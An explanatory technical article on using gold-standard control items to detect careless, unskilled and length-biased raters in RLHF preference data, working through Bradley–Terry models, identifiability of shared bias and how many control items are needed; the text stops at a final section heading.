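# Gold-standard control items for detecting biased raters in preference data

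## Control items, preference data and kinds of rater error

Companies that build AI chatbots pay raters to read a prompt and two responses and pick the better response. Some raters are AI models. The developer trains the chatbot on a large collection of these picks, known as preference data. Nobody can check every pick by hand, so organisers often mix in control items, also called gold items, which are questions whose right answers they fixed in advance.

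The practice comes from crowdsourcing and survey research. Jin, Carman and colleagues (2018), in *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods*, describe two ways crowdsourcing platforms use control questions. New workers take an entry quiz of only control questions, and those who pass get more of them later, hidden among the ordinary questions. A platform typically discards all the answers of a worker who scores too low.

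Organisers developed control items mainly to catch careless or dishonest work. A rater who reads carefully but consistently prefers longer or more confident-sounding responses is harder to detect, and control items may not catch this bias. A chatbot that learns from that rater's choices can acquire the same preference.

### From a comparison to a trained model

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, write a record of preference data as a prompt, two responses and a label, which is 1 if the rater preferred the first response and 0 otherwise. Developers usually call the preferred response "chosen" and the other "rejected". These names can mislead, because one response is chosen even when both are wrong.

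Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to use these records. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks it into four steps. First, raters rank a model's outputs. Where several raters judged the same outputs, the developer combines their votes, for instance by majority. The developer then uses the results to train a reward model, which can give any response a score. Finally, the developer uses those scores to adjust the chatbot so that high-scoring responses become more likely. No rater has read most of the responses scored in that last step, so a habit of the raters can spread well beyond the pairs they judged.

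The link between votes and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, the standard model of comparisons. If response A has score *s*(A) and response B has score *s*(B), the chance that a rater prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*(A) − *s*(B)))

The difference is in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of picking A. A difference of 0 means a 50% chance of picking A, 0.5 means 62%, 1 means 73%, 2 means 88%, 3 means 95% and 4 means 98%. Negative values mirror these, so −1 means 27%. The quality gap between two responses is this difference for an unbiased rater.

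Training a reward model uses the formula to infer scores from raters' picks. For each record, the reward model scores both responses, the formula converts the difference into a probability for the rater's pick, and the penalty is minus the logarithm of that probability. The penalty is 0.31 if the chosen response scores 1 higher than the rejected one and 1.31 if it scores 1 lower. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total penalty, which doesn't depend on why the raters made their picks. If they picked responses because they were long, the simplest way to fit their picks is to give long responses higher scores.

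Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the pairs, most often with a method called direct preference optimization. That method uses the same Bradley–Terry formula, so it has the same problem.

### Four kinds of rater

*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) adds one bias term per rater to the Bradley–Terry model. When only one of the two responses has a certain feature, such as being longer, the log-odds of picking that response are its quality advantage plus the rater's bias. If two responses are equally good, a rater with a length bias of 1 picks the longer one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased rater.

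Unlike biased raters, careless raters make errors that favour no feature of the text, provided the organiser shuffles the order of the responses. Liu and colleagues model careless raters as people who switch between judging properly and tossing a coin. *Data Quality in Crowdsourcing and Spamming Behavior Detection* (2024) describes two typical patterns, guessing at random and always choosing the same option. When the order is shuffled, always choosing the first option has the same effect as choosing at random.

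An unskilled rater does read, but cannot tell good from bad very well, perhaps because the question needs algebra or medical knowledge that the rater lacks. A simple way to represent this is to shrink the quality gap: where a skilled rater responds to a gap of 2, the unskilled one responds to a gap of 1. (Liu and colleagues use this same formula for low effort, and from the votes alone it is hard to tell low effort from low skill.)

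The remaining kind of rater error is bias, which can be individual or shared. An individually biased rater has a leaning that others in the pool do not share, such as a preference for or against long answers. With shared bias, everyone in the pool leans the same way. Most real pools probably contain some of both, so it makes sense to split each rater's bias into the pool's average bias and the rater's deviation from it, as Ferrara and colleagues do.

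Older work on crowdsourcing did not always count such leanings as errors. Jin and colleagues treat a worker's preference for certain features as independent of ability, with no effect on whether the answer is correct. That is reasonable for their example, judging whether the clothes in a picture are fashionable, but not when the longer of two responses is wrong, because a preference for length then leads raters to choose the wrong response.

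### Why averaging removes some errors and not others

The usual remedy for unreliable raters is to ask several of them. If three people answer a yes-or-no question and one makes a mistake, the majority is still right, as *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022) explains. A careless rater who reads half the pairs and guesses on the rest is right 69% of the time on pairs that a good rater gets right 88% of the time. The majority vote of three such raters is right 77% of the time, and the majority vote of 25 is right about 98% of the time, as long as they err independently. Majority voting also improves accuracy for unskilled raters if they do even slightly better than chance.

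Raters' personal biases also tend to cancel out when they point in different directions. *AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a statistical test of whether an AI judge can replace human annotators. In its simulations, each annotator had a personal bias, but the test still passed the better model at least 98% of the time and the worse one at most 2%, even when no two items shared an annotator.

When raters share a bias, however, adding more votes can make the majority less accurate. Suppose the shorter of two responses is better by a quality gap of 1, and every rater has a bias of 1.5 toward longer responses. Each rater then picks the better response only 38% of the time. A majority vote of three raters is right 32% of the time, and a majority vote of 25 is right about 10% of the time.

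The same thing happens inside the reward model, which in effect averages over many pairs even if each pair gets a single vote. Its inputs are the prompt and the response, not the rater's identity. Ferrara and colleagues prove that a trained model therefore cannot represent the raters' individual departures from the average, but can represent the average as a bonus for the feature. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, reach a similar conclusion about raters who work under stress. Their paper is a hypothesis and has no data on real raters, but the arithmetic holds for any shared leaning. If the leaning moves the vote between two equal responses from 50% to 53%, a reward model that fits the votes learns a score difference of about 0.12. That difference is small for one pair, but it does not shrink as the dataset grows, and the later training step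 rewards the chatbot for exploiting it.

Length is one source of bias, and agreement with the user is another. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) finds that the average bias toward agreement, across pairs where one response agrees with the user and the other is true, determines the direction of the reward model's error.

Agreement between raters does not protect against shared bias. In *JABER*, Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) describe a pair of responses where an annotator favours the longer one and two reviewers in turn confirm the choice. A quality-control system that treats the two confirmations as independent assigns more confidence to the label after each one, even though all three raters may simply prefer long responses.

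### One question in several forms

A control item adds an answer that comes from outside the rater pool. How much it reveals depends on its form. Consider the prompt "Which planet has the shortest day?" and two invented responses: "Jupiter. It turns once in just under ten hours." and "Jupiter, the largest planet, turns once in just under ten hours, so its day is less than half as long as Earth's." This is an ordinary comparison, since both responses are correct and raters may reasonably differ over which is better. Small changes can turn it into each of the common checks.

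| Form | One response | The other response | Expected pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed check | "Jupiter. It turns once in just under ten hours. Please select this response." | "Jupiter, the largest planet, turns once in just under ten hours, so its day is less than half as long as Earth's." | The one with the instruction |
| Off-topic distractor | "Jupiter. It turns once in just under ten hours." | "Whisk the eggs with a little milk and cook them slowly over a low heat." | Jupiter |
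| Gold pair, congruent | "Jupiter has the shortest day. It is the largest of the planets, yet it turns once in just under ten hours." | "Mercury. It is the closest to the Sun." | Jupiter (also the longer) |
| Gold pair, incongruent | "Jupiter. It turns once in just under ten hours." | "Mercury has the shortest day. It is the smallest planet and the closest to the Sun, and it completes its orbit in only 88 days." | Jupiter (the shorter) |
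| Matched pair | "Jupiter. It turns once in just under ten hours." | "The planet that has the shortest day is the planet Jupiter. The time that Jupiter takes to turn once is just under ten hours." | Neither; an even split over many votes |

The instructed check tests only whether the rater read the text, so a rater who strongly prefers long answers or knows no astronomy still passes it easily. The off-topic distractor is slightly harder because the rater has to notice what the response is about. But the two responses differ so much in quality that a moderate bias hardly ever changes which one the rater picks.

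A gold pair is an ordinary-looking comparison in which one response is known to be better. Liu and colleagues say that the answer should be certain and that the format should match the rest of the work, so that raters behave as they do elsewhere. A gold pair can test skill as well as attention. It can also test for bias, depending on which response has the feature under test, such as greater length. The pair is congruent if the better response has the feature, which pulls a biased rater toward the right answer, and incongruent if the worse response has it, which pulls the rater toward the wrong one.

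The two responses in a matched pair have the same content but differ in one feature. Neither choice is wrong, so a single vote can't show bias. Over many votes, a consistent departure from an even split directly measures bias for or against that feature.

The Bradley–Terry model predicts how four raters would perform on gold pairs with a quality gap of 2. The careless rater guesses on half the items, the unskilled rater perceives half the gap, and the biased rater has a length bias of 1.

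| Rater | Correct on congruent pairs | Correct on incongruent pairs | Picks the longer response in matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, skilled and unbiased | 88% | 88% | 50% |
| Careless | 69% | 69% | 50% |
| Unskilled | 73% | 73% | 50% |
| Biased toward length | 95% | 73% | 73% |

The biased rater is more accurate than the unbiased one on congruent pairs. The bias shows in the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of gold pair, which is 22 percentage points for this rater and zero for everyone else. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses this difference to measure length bias in AI judges, which it defines as accuracy where the better answer is longer minus accuracy where it is shorter. An organiser who records only a total score cannot see this difference. The table also doesn't show whether a bias is individual or shared, because one rater's results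 look the same in both cases. To find out, the organiser has to compare the whole pool's ratings with the known answers.

### Bias needs a standard

All of this assumes that somebody knows which response is better, which can be hard to tell when the responses differ in length. Longer responses are often better because they contain more. In the original comparisons of *JudgmentBench* (2026), which had outputs of deliberately different quality, the longer output was the better one 99.3% of the time. *JudgmentBench* notes that the extra length may carry useful analysis, so a preference for it is not by itself a bias. But gold pairs from such a collection would nearly all be congruent, with the better response also the longer one, so a rater who only counted words would get a near-perfect score.

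So bias has to mean a preference for length beyond what length adds to quality under the task's instructions. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) take this approach with reward models in *One Bias After Another*, and say explicitly that their target is "not global length neutrality". They use school mathematics problems, where correctness is easy to check, and for each one they produce a concise correct answer, a verbose correct answer and an incorrect answer. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct one is concise or verbose.

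A confident tone needs a more elaborate standard because its value depends on whether the answer is correct. Fein and colleagues rank a plain correct answer first, then a correct answer with a hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure", then a hedged incorrect answer, and a plain incorrect answer last. A rater who always prefers the confident version is therefore right about correct answers and wrong about incorrect ones. Under this ranking, one answer in a matched pair is always better, even if the two differ only in the hedge.

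Ferrara and colleagues prove that one cannot tell from votes alone whether a feature is truly valuable or every rater is equally biased toward it, so somebody has to choose the standard. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) calls one way of choosing it "prescriptive" annotation, in which the organisers write a single view of the task into the guidelines and treat disagreement as a sign that annotators misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were inadequate. Coyne makes the related point that gold labels suit projects where raters extend the designers' own judgment to new cases, but not projects where raters are supposed to represent the public, whose tastes the designers have no authority to mark as wrong.

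In the planet example, if the instructions are to choose the shortest complete answer, the padded response is worse and the matched pair becomes an incongruent gold pair. If the instructions are only to choose the response the rater likes more, a rater who likes long answers makes no mistake by choosing the padded one, so the pair has no right answer and can't be used as a control item.

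## Theory: what known answers can reveal about a rater's bias

Once an organiser has chosen a standard, the simplest measure of a rater is the share of control items the rater gets wrong. Labelling researchers have long known that this number mixes different kinds of mistake.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to measure how often observers make errors in patient records. Their model gives each observer, or rater, a table now usually called a confusion matrix. As Jin and colleagues describe it, the matrix has one row for each possible true answer, and each row lists the rater's chances of giving each response when that answer is true. If a rater calls some cats dogs but never calls a dog a cat, the matrix shows errors only in the cat row, while a single error rate would hide that the errors all go in one direction.

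### Correctable bias and irreducible error

Ipeirotis, in *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk*, gives an example from a project that sorted websites for advertisers. If 85% of the sites suit a general audience and 15% are pornographic, a spammer who marks every site as suitable is wrong only 15% of the time. A conscientious worker who gets 80% of each kind right is wrong 20% of the time. An organiser who ranks workers by error rate would keep the spammer and drop the conscientious worker.

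The same slides also give the opposite case, a rater with a high error rate whose labels are still useful. The chief executive of AdSafe, the company behind the project, also rated sites, on a four-step scale from general audience to pornographic. The executive was much stricter than the scheme intended, marking 80% of general-audience sites as needing parental guidance and every parental-guidance site as restricted. If 85% of sites are general-audience and the other three ratings make up 5% each, the executive's error rate is 73%. But the errors are so regular that somebody who knows the pattern can correct nearly all of them. Any site the executive marks "parental guidance" is really a general-audience site. Only the "restricted" label is ambiguous, because half the sites that get it are parental-guidance sites. Replacing each label with the best guess leaves 5% of sites wrong. The spammer's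 errors can't be corrected this way, because the spammer gives every site the same label.

*Quality Management on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Ipeirotis, Provost and Wang, 2010) separates recoverable biases, like the executive's, from the true error rate, which no relabelling can fix. To score a worker, the slides divide the doubt that remains about the true answer after seeing the worker's label by the doubt that remains after seeing a spammer's label, then subtract the result from 1. With the mix of sites above, the executive scores about 0.8 and the spammer 0.

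To use a confusion matrix on preference data, the organiser has to choose what the rows represent. Suppose one row is for pairs where the longer response is better (congruent pairs) and the other is for pairs where the shorter one is better (incongruent pairs). The rater's probability of being correct in each row is then the pass rate on that type of gold pair. The website spammer corresponds to a rater who always picks the longer response, and whose error rate is therefore the share of gold pairs that are incongruent.

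The rows don't reveal a length bias if they stand for "the first response is better" and "the second response is better". When the organiser shuffles the order of the responses and uses equal numbers of congruent and incongruent pairs with a quality gap of 2, a rater with a length bias of 1 is right 84% of the time in each row and looks like an unbiased rater who is a little less skilled. Some of the simplified models that Jin and colleagues survey assume that a rater's chance of being right is the same whatever the true answer is. Such a model cannot represent a length bias, even if its rows separate congruent from incongruent pairs.

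A moderate length bias is partly recoverable, like the executive's strictness. Take a rater with a bias of 1 who judges pairs with a quality gap of 1, half of them congruent. The response this rater votes for is the better one 81% of the time when it is the shorter of the two, but only 64% of the time when it is the longer. For an unbiased rater, both figures are 73%. A vote against the rater's leaning is better evidence, and the BA-DPO method of Ferrara and colleagues uses this in training. If the chatbot has no learned preference between two responses yet, BA-DPO gives this rater's vote a weight of 0.27 if it is for the longer one and 0.73 if it is for the shorter one, while standard training uses 0.5 for both. Weighting votes this way requires knowing how large the bias is.

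### Estimating errors without known answers

Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate confusion matrices without knowing the true answers, provided several raters judge the same items. The procedure starts by treating the majority vote on each item as correct. It then estimates each rater's error rates against those provisional answers, revises the answers by giving more weight to the raters who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. The organiser can easily include control items by holding their answers fixed while the procedure revises the rest.

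Whether the procedure can reveal a bias that every rater shares depends on an assumption about the items. Suppose all raters have a length bias of 1.5 and every pair has a quality gap of exactly 1. The longer response then gets 92% of votes where it is better and 62% where it is worse. With enough votes per pair, the procedure can separate these two clusters and identify the shorter response as better throughout the 62% cluster, even though the majority voted against it.

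Real pairs vary in their quality gaps, so they don't form two neat clusters. A 62 to 38 split in favor of the longer response can come from biased raters choosing a worse response or from unbiased raters choosing one that is better by 0.5. The Bradley–Terry model is more realistic than the two-cluster model because it allows every pair its own gap, but without the two clusters, the vote splits no longer reveal the shared bias.

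### The biased Bradley–Terry model

With a bias term, the Bradley–Terry model for rater *k* becomes:

log-odds of picking A over B = *s*(A) − *s*(B) + θ*ₖ* × (*f*(A) − *f*(B))

Here *s* is true quality, *f* is 1 if a response has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and θ*ₖ* is the rater's bias. If both responses have the feature, or neither does, the bias term is zero and the vote depends on quality alone.

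Several recent papers use versions of this model for AI judges. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the quality gap by the judge's sensitivity and adds separate terms for position, length and whether the response comes from the judge's own model family. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends similar terms to keep a model's rating from depending on which judges rated it.

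Treating length as a 0-or-1 feature is a simplification, because responses can differ in length by any amount. Ferrara and colleagues count a response as long when it has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other one. The OSCAR model uses the logarithm of the ratio of the two lengths. In that model, a rater with a bias of 1 toward a response twice as long has a bias of 2 toward one four times as long. An organiser who measures bias on gold pairs with extreme differences in length would therefore overstate its effect on ordinary pairs, unless the calculation accounts for the ratio.

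### What votes cannot determine

Ferrara and colleagues prove that, in this model, votes determine the difference between any two raters' biases but not the average bias across raters.

| Rater | How often the rater picks the longer response | Bias if the responses are equally good | Bias if the longer ones are better by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 62% | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Ben | 73% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Carla | 82% | 1.5 | 0.5 |

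Both right-hand columns fit the votes perfectly. In both, Ben's bias is 0.5 above Anna's, and Carla's is 0.5 above Ben's. But Ben is strongly biased in one column and unbiased in the other, and Anna goes from liking length too much to liking it too little. More votes would make the percentages more precise but wouldn't help show which column is correct.

The proof starts with two sets of qualities and biases that predict the same votes. In a pair where only one response is long, if the long response's quality advantage is larger by 1 in the second set, then the bias of every rater who judged that pair must be lower by 1, or the predictions for that rater would change. If one of those raters also judged another such pair with a new rater, the new rater's bias must be lower by 1 too. If chains of shared pairs like these link the whole pool, which random assignment normally ensures, every rater's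 bias must shift by the same amount, and only the size of that shift is left undetermined. Comparisons between two long responses don't help determine it, because their bias term is zero and they show only which long response is better.

The free number matters in practice because it can be large. Ferrara and colleagues analysed MultiPref, a public dataset in which four of 227 annotators judged each pair, and found that the longer response won with log-odds of 0.99, or about 73% of the time. By the theorem, the votes cannot show how much of that 0.99 comes from bias and how much comes from the extra content that long answers often have.

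In a simulation with 60 artificial annotators, a method for estimating rater bias produced estimates that had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the true biases. This is good evidence that the method recovers differences between raters, but the correlation would be just as high if every estimate were wrong by the same amount.

The missing number has to come from outside the votes. Ferrara and colleagues consider supplying it by either keeping the feature as common as it was in the chatbot before preference training or choosing a target for how often it should appear. They call this choice "a normative decision". Neither option uses evidence about the raters, so neither shows how biased they were. Ferrara and colleagues also suggest estimating the average from a small set of judgments by annotators already known to be unbiased.

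The same problem arises with AI judges that favour their own family of models, but it is easier to solve there. The OSCAR paper (Liu et al.) gives an example with two model families, each supplying one chatbot and one judge. Each judge splits its votes evenly between the chatbots. This could mean that the chatbots are equally good and the judges are fair, or that one chatbot is better and the judges' family biases exactly cancel the difference. A judge from a third family would distinguish these cases, because neither chatbot belongs to its family. No rater's origin guarantees neutrality about length in this way, so neutrality or quality must be established independently.

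### Estimating bias from gold pairs

A gold pair supplies outside information about quality, usually only which response is better, not by how much. That is sometimes enough to prove a bias. If a rater fails more than half of a set of incongruent pairs that all have the same quality gap, the bias must be larger than the gap. But a rater who passes 73% of them might be unbiased and facing a gap of 1, or biased and facing a gap of 2.

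Combining congruent and incongruent pairs removes the ambiguity. If both kinds have the same quality gap *q*, the model gives:

log-odds of passing a congruent pair = *q* + θ

log-odds of passing an incongruent pair = *q* − θ

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels *q* and leaves 2θ, so the rater's bias is half the difference between the two log-odds:

θ = ½ × (log-odds of passing congruent pairs − log-odds of passing incongruent pairs)

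The organiser doesn't need to know the gap, as long as it is the same for both kinds of pair. A rater who passes 88% of congruent pairs and 50% of incongruent pairs has log-odds of 2 and 0. Half the difference gives the rater's bias, which is 1, and half the sum gives the gap as the rater perceives it, which is also 1. An unskilled rater perceives a smaller gap, so low skill reduces the sum but doesn't change the difference.

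The table shows the expected pass rates of an unbiased rater and of a rater with a length bias of 1.

| Quality gap | Unbiased rater, either kind | Biased rater, congruent | Biased rater, incongruent | Biased rater, equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 88.1% | 50.0% | 69.0% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 95.3% | 73.1% | 84.2% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 99.3% | 95.3% | 97.3% |

When gold pairs are easy, with a gap of 4, the biased rater clears a 90% pass mark on both kinds, even though the same rater picks the longer of two equally good responses 73% of the time. A moderate bias hardly shows on easy gold pairs, which are the natural ones to write because their answers are beyond dispute.

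The formula for θ works at any gap in principle. At a gap of 4, though, it compares one failure in about 150 congruent pairs with one in about 21 incongruent pairs, so it needs a lot of items. Ordinary carelessness can also badly distort the estimate. If the biased rater guesses without reading on 5% of items, the expected pass rates at a gap of 4 fall to 97% and 93%, and the formula gives a bias of 0.42 instead of 1. At a gap of 1, the same carelessness reduces the estimate only to 0.91. Gold pairs that a good rater sometimes gets wrong are therefore much better for measuring bias, though it is harder to be sure of their answers.

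### Why the total score misleads

In an equal mix of congruent and incongruent pairs, the biased rater's total score is a little lower than the unbiased rater's, which an organiser could easily mistake for slightly weaker judgment. In the OSCAR paper, Liu and colleagues calculate the size of this effect for AI judges that favour whichever response appears first. Showing every pair in both orders and averaging the votes removes the visible preference for the first position, but makes the judge appear less sensitive to quality. For close pairs, its apparent sensitivity is the true value times 1 − *D*², where *D* is the rate at which it picks the first of two equal responses minus the rate at which it picks the second. A judge that picks the first one 90% of the time has a *D* of 0.8 and appears only 36% as sensitive as it is.

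The same algebra applies to length when half the gold pairs are congruent. For a rater with a length bias of 1, *D* is 0.46 (73% minus 27%), so the rater's apparent sensitivity is 79% of the true value. Someone looking for unskilled raters would therefore flag this one because of length bias rather than low skill.

Liu and colleagues found this effect in real data. Across 15 AI judges, the loss of apparent sensitivity from leaving out position closely followed the formula, with a correlation of 0.99. On one dataset, the model Mixtral-8x7B was the second least sensitive of 20 judges, but it rose to 15th when the analysis allowed for position bias. If an organiser had dropped the three least sensitive judges, allowing for position bias would have changed which three were dropped on three of the four datasets. The distortion from length may be smaller for these judges, because a length term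 improved predictions much less than a position term on the same datasets.

With an unequal mix, the biased rater can outscore the unbiased one. This happens when more than 61% of the gold pairs are congruent for a gap of 1, and more than 72% for a gap of 4. Gold pairs taken from ordinary data can easily exceed these levels, and total scores then favour raters who prefer longer responses.

### When the quality gaps differ

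The estimate of θ assumes that congruent and incongruent pairs are equally hard for an unbiased rater. If they aren't, the estimate is off by half the difference between their gaps. Suppose the congruent pairs have a gap of 3 and the incongruent pairs a gap of 1. An unbiased rater passes 95% of the congruent pairs and 73% of the incongruent ones, the same rates as a rater with a bias of 1 when both gaps are 2. If the gaps are swapped, a rater with a bias of 1 passes 88% of both kinds and appears to have no bias.

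One way to make the gaps equal is to write a right and a wrong answer to the same question, each in a short and a long version. The long right answer and the short wrong one form a congruent pair, and the short right answer and the long wrong one form an incongruent pair. Both pairs then have the same difference between right and wrong. Fein and colleagues used concise and verbose answers to mathematics problems, which come close to this design.

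The extra length may itself affect quality. If it adds *v* to quality under the task's instructions, it widens the gap in the congruent pair by *v* and narrows the gap in the incongruent pair by *v*, so the formula gives θ + *v* instead of θ. If the result is 1, the rater's bias is 1 when the extra words add nothing, 0.6 when they are useful explanation that adds 0.4, and 1.5 when they are padding that lowers quality by 0.5. Matched pairs also measure θ + *v*.

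This is the free number from the theorem again. Someone still has to decide how much length is worth, but with gold pairs they decide in advance and apply the decision to particular examples, where others can check it. Gold pairs can also narrow the disagreement, because people who can't agree on what explanation is worth in general may still agree that repeating the question in different words is worth nothing.

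Any feature that tends to accompany length in the gold pairs causes the same kind of error. If the longer versions also have headings and bullet points, the estimate combines a bias toward length with a bias toward formatting. In MultiPref, responses with formatting won about as often as longer ones did, with log-odds of 0.98, so mixing the two biases could easily double or halve an estimate.

Unequal gaps and disputes about *v* do not affect comparisons between raters who answer the same gold pairs. Both errors add the same amount to every rater's estimate, so a rater whose estimate is 0.8 above a colleague's is more biased by 0.8. But ordinary votes already reveal such differences, as the theorem shows. Gold pairs add an estimate of the pool's average bias, which does depend on equal gaps and an agreed standard.

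This suggests that an organiser can use gold pairs to estimate the raters' average bias, as well as for the usual pass mark. The average is a single number, so the organiser can estimate it by pooling all raters' gold answers instead of collecting many from each rater. If the average bias is large, dismissing the worst raters will not help much, because the remaining raters share most of it. The organiser can instead correct for the bias in training or change the instructions.

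### Gold that shares the bias

The analysis so far assumes that the gold answers are correct. If the people who write them have the same bias as the raters, they will sometimes mark the wrong response as better. For example, if the shorter response is truly better by 0.5 and the gold author has a length bias of 1, the longer response looks better to the author by 0.5 and becomes the gold answer. A rater with the same bias then passes this item 62% of the time, while an unbiased rater passes it only 38% of the time.

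Using majority votes as gold answers causes the same problem. In the earlier example of 25 raters with a shared length bias of 1.5, the majority was wrong about 90% of the time. Another rater with the same bias would agree with that majority on 60% of such pairs, while an unbiased rater would agree on only 32%.

Selecting gold pairs with a reward model can distort the bias estimate even if every gold answer is correct, so checking the answers would not reveal the problem. An organiser might keep only the pairs where an existing reward model scores the better response at least, say, 3 points higher. If the reward model gives long responses a bonus of 1, a congruent pair needs a true gap of only 2 to qualify, while an incongruent pair needs a gap of 4. The selected incongruent pairs are therefore much easier. At these gaps, a rater who shares the reward model's bias passes 95% of both kinds,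 and the formula gives a bias of exactly 0. An unbiased rater passes 88% of the congruent pairs and 98% of the incongruent pairs, so they get a lower total and appear to dislike length.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that a whole pool might come to share a bias because raters under sustained strain may begin to prefer responses that offer immediate emotional validation. In their example, the share of votes for such responses rises from 50% to 53%, assuming that strain affects a fifth of the votes and makes each of those 15 percentage points more likely to favour such a response.

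If raters who work in the same place also tend to vary together, the average shift stays the same but becomes harder to measure. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, give only as much information as 48 independent raters. An organiser who pools gold answers to estimate the average bias would then get a much less certain result than the same number of independent raters would give. These figures are illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that nobody has directly measured the correlation among such raters.

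The hypothesis is still useful for thinking about control items. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that developers often evaluate a reward model by its agreement with votes held back from training, and that this check cannot reveal a shift if the same raters cast those votes. Gold answers written by people under the same strain would have the same weakness. Even with perfect gold answers, an entry quiz would miss a bias that develops over weeks of work. To detect it, the organiser would have to keep mixing gold pairs into the work and compare early results with later ones.

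## Theory: how many control items are needed and how paid raters respond

Each control item takes the place of an item the organiser wanted judged. In *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013) worked out how many control items to use given this trade-off.

### The square-root rule

In the simplest model, workers estimate numbers such as prices. Each answer is the true value plus the worker's constant bias and random noise. Every worker answers the same number of items, and the organiser decides how many of them are control items. Using too few gives only a rough estimate of each worker's bias, but using too many leaves few answers for the target items, whose true values the organiser wants to learn.

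The simplest way to use the control items has two stages. The organiser averages each worker's errors on the control items to estimate that worker's bias. The organiser then subtracts this estimate from the worker's other answers and averages the corrected answers to each target item. With *k* control items per worker and *r* workers per target item, the expected squared error is:

(σ² / *r*) × (1 + 1/*k*)

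Here σ² is the variance of the noise, and the 1/*k* term comes from not knowing the biases exactly. Raising *k* shrinks that term but also lowers *r*, because workers have less time for target items. The best *k* is roughly the square root of the number of items each worker answers.

For 100 items per worker, the exact formula gives 9 as the best number of control items. The error is about two-thirds higher with 1 or 50 control items, but it stays within 8% of the minimum with anything from 5 to 20. If workers differ in how noisy they are as well as in their biases, the best number rises to 15, because the control items have to measure both.

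The other method, joint estimation, also uses workers' answers to the target items. These already show how the workers' biases differ, so fewer control items are needed. The best number per worker is about the number of items each worker answers divided by the square root of the number of target items. With 100 items per worker and as many workers as target items, that is about 3 control items per worker for 1,000 target items and 1 for 10,000.

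The number of control items needed never reaches zero, because comparing workers with each other cannot reveal a bias that they all share. On NeurIPS's review page for *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, a reviewer asked about a crowd whose average is always off by the same amount, and Liu, Steyvers and Ihler replied that this case needs at least one control item. In one of their datasets, which comes close to this case, 155 undergraduates estimated the prices of 80 household items, and every student tended to guess too low. A model that allowed for bias predicted the prices much better than one that allowed only for differences in noise. A second dataset, of forecasts for American football games, had no systematic bias, and the noise model did better.

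Joint estimation works well only if the model of raters is roughly right. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler simulated workers with biases and then analysed their answers with a model that assumed no bias. Under that model, joint estimation needed almost half of all items to be control items and was still less accurate than the two-stage method. An organiser whose model has no term for length could have the same problem.

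The square-root rule doesn't apply directly to preference data. A guess of $40 for a $50 item shows the direction and size of the error, while a vote on a gold pair is only right or wrong. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler expected the square root to hold for such labels as well, multiplied by a constant that depends on the model. The rule is also meant to make combined answers accurate, which takes fewer control items than judging one rater fairly.

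Li and Liu (2015), in *Cheaper and Better*, studied right-or-wrong labels. They scored each worker by the share of control questions (usually 10) answered correctly, and chose a small group of the best. Their selection rule favours workers whose scores are more certain, and it often did as well as using many more workers. But its theory assumes each worker is equally accurate whatever the right answer is, so it doesn't cover workers with a length bias.

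### Flagging one biased rater

Suppose an organiser wants to know whether a particular rater has a length bias of 1. The organiser accepts a 5% chance of flagging an unbiased rater and wants an 80% chance of flagging a biased one. The number of incongruent pairs needed follows from a standard formula in SAS's *The POWER Procedure*, the manual for a statistics program:

*N* = ((0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)) + 1.64 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀))) / (*p* − *p*₀))²

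Here *p*₀ is the unbiased rater's failure rate and *p* is the biased rater's. The formula uses a normal approximation for the number of failures. The last column of the table applies the same formula to a careless rater who guesses on 20% of the pairs and otherwise judges without bias.

| Quality gap | Unbiased rater fails | Biased rater fails | Pairs needed to flag the biased rater | Pairs needed to flag the careless rater |
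|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 50% | 25 | 588 |
| 2 | 12% | 27% | 37 | 130 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 12% | 76 | 50 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 4.7% | 183 | 26 |

Easy gold pairs are better for detecting careless raters, and hard ones for detecting biased raters. Almost everyone who reads an easy pair judges it correctly, so errors suggest carelessness. But a moderate bias causes few extra errors on easy pairs. With about 180 pairs at a gap of 4, the organiser has to distinguish a moderately biased rater, who fails about 9, from an unbiased one, who fails about 3.

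Even 25 pairs is optimistic, because it assumes that the organiser knows how often an unbiased rater fails and that the rater isn't simply unskilled. Comparing the rater's results on congruent and incongruent pairs avoids both assumptions, but takes about 18 pairs of each kind at a gap of 1 and nearly 200 of each at a gap of 4. Wrongly flagging 5% of unbiased raters is also a high false alarm rate for a large pool. Reducing it to 0.1% raises the number of pairs needed from 25 to about 60.

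A typical check is much shorter. Suppose the organiser uses ten easy gold pairs with a gap of 4 and requires eight correct answers. A random clicker passes about 5% of the time, while the biased rater passes over 99% of the time, even if all ten pairs are incongruent. The check therefore removes most random clickers but almost no raters with a moderate length bias. Requiring all ten correct answers would fail 38% of such biased raters, but also 17% of unbiased ones.

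### Estimating the pool's average bias

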